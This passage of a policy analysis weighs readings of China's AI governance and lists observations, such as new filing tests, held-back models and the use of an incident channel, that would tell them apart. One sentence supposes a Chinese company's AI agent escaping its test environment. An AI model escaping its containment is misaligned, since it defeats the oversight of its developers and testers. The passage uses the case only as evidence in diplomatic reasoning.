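Beijing would still have to accept the tests as fair. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and Beijing called the charge groundless, according to Lim and Kok. Beijing used much the same language in 2018, but delegates treated the scientists' study with respect even while attacking the campaign group. The measurements came from an international network with no stake in the foam business, whereas the agencies that made the AI accusation work for China's main competitor. A testing body with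 members from several countries, including China, would be more likely to persuade Beijing to act.

### Observations that would separate the readings

More filings, larger removal totals and further speeches about human control fit all four readings, so they do little to help distinguish between them.

| Observation | Reading it would support | Reading it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| The CAC adds cyberattacks and biological weapons to its filing tests | Groundwork for commitments | Political control |
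| The next generation of standards adds political tests and still omits dangerous capabilities | Political control | Groundwork for commitments |
| Officials hold back a leading Chinese model over safety while American rivals release theirs | Groundwork for commitments | Growth and rivalry |
| A leading developer causes a serious incident and officials respond with a private warning | Growth and rivalry | Groundwork for commitments |
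| AI talks continue through a new dispute over Taiwan or chips | Groundwork for commitments | Steadying relations |
| Beijing cancels AI talks in protest at an unrelated American decision | Steadying relations | Groundwork for commitments |

Some of these would need careful interpretation. If officials held back a strong model, they might be trying to keep it from foreigners, which the commerce ministry discussed doing in the summer of 2026. An order to hold it back would count as a safety measure only if it also restricted dangerous uses inside China. A private warning would be hard to detect, so outsiders might have to infer it from the absence of any published penalty.

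The make-up of the next Chinese delegation could be an early clue to whether the talks are general diplomacy. That would seem less likely if technical officials from the CAC and researchers who test models led the delegation. If He Lifeng's trade team led it again, that would be slight evidence for general diplomacy, although the Americans also sent their treasury secretary in September.

Use of the incident channel would be more informative. If a Chinese company's agent escaped its test environment and Beijing warned Washington before the Americans had noticed, the warning would embarrass the company and give information to a rival. A government interested only in appearing cooperative would have little reason to send it. A warning about an attack by criminals would be weaker evidence, since Beijing would lose almost nothing by sending it.

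The strongest evidence on whether Beijing would accept binding commitments would have to come from its response to an offer. Washington has not proposed a binding limit with inspections on both sides, so Beijing has not had one to refuse. The two governments could begin with joint tests of whether released models help people make biological weapons, which would not require either to open its laboratories. If Washington offered to submit its own models and Beijing still declined, the refusal would lower the odds of a binding agreement far more than China's current lack of a rule on dangerous capabilities does.
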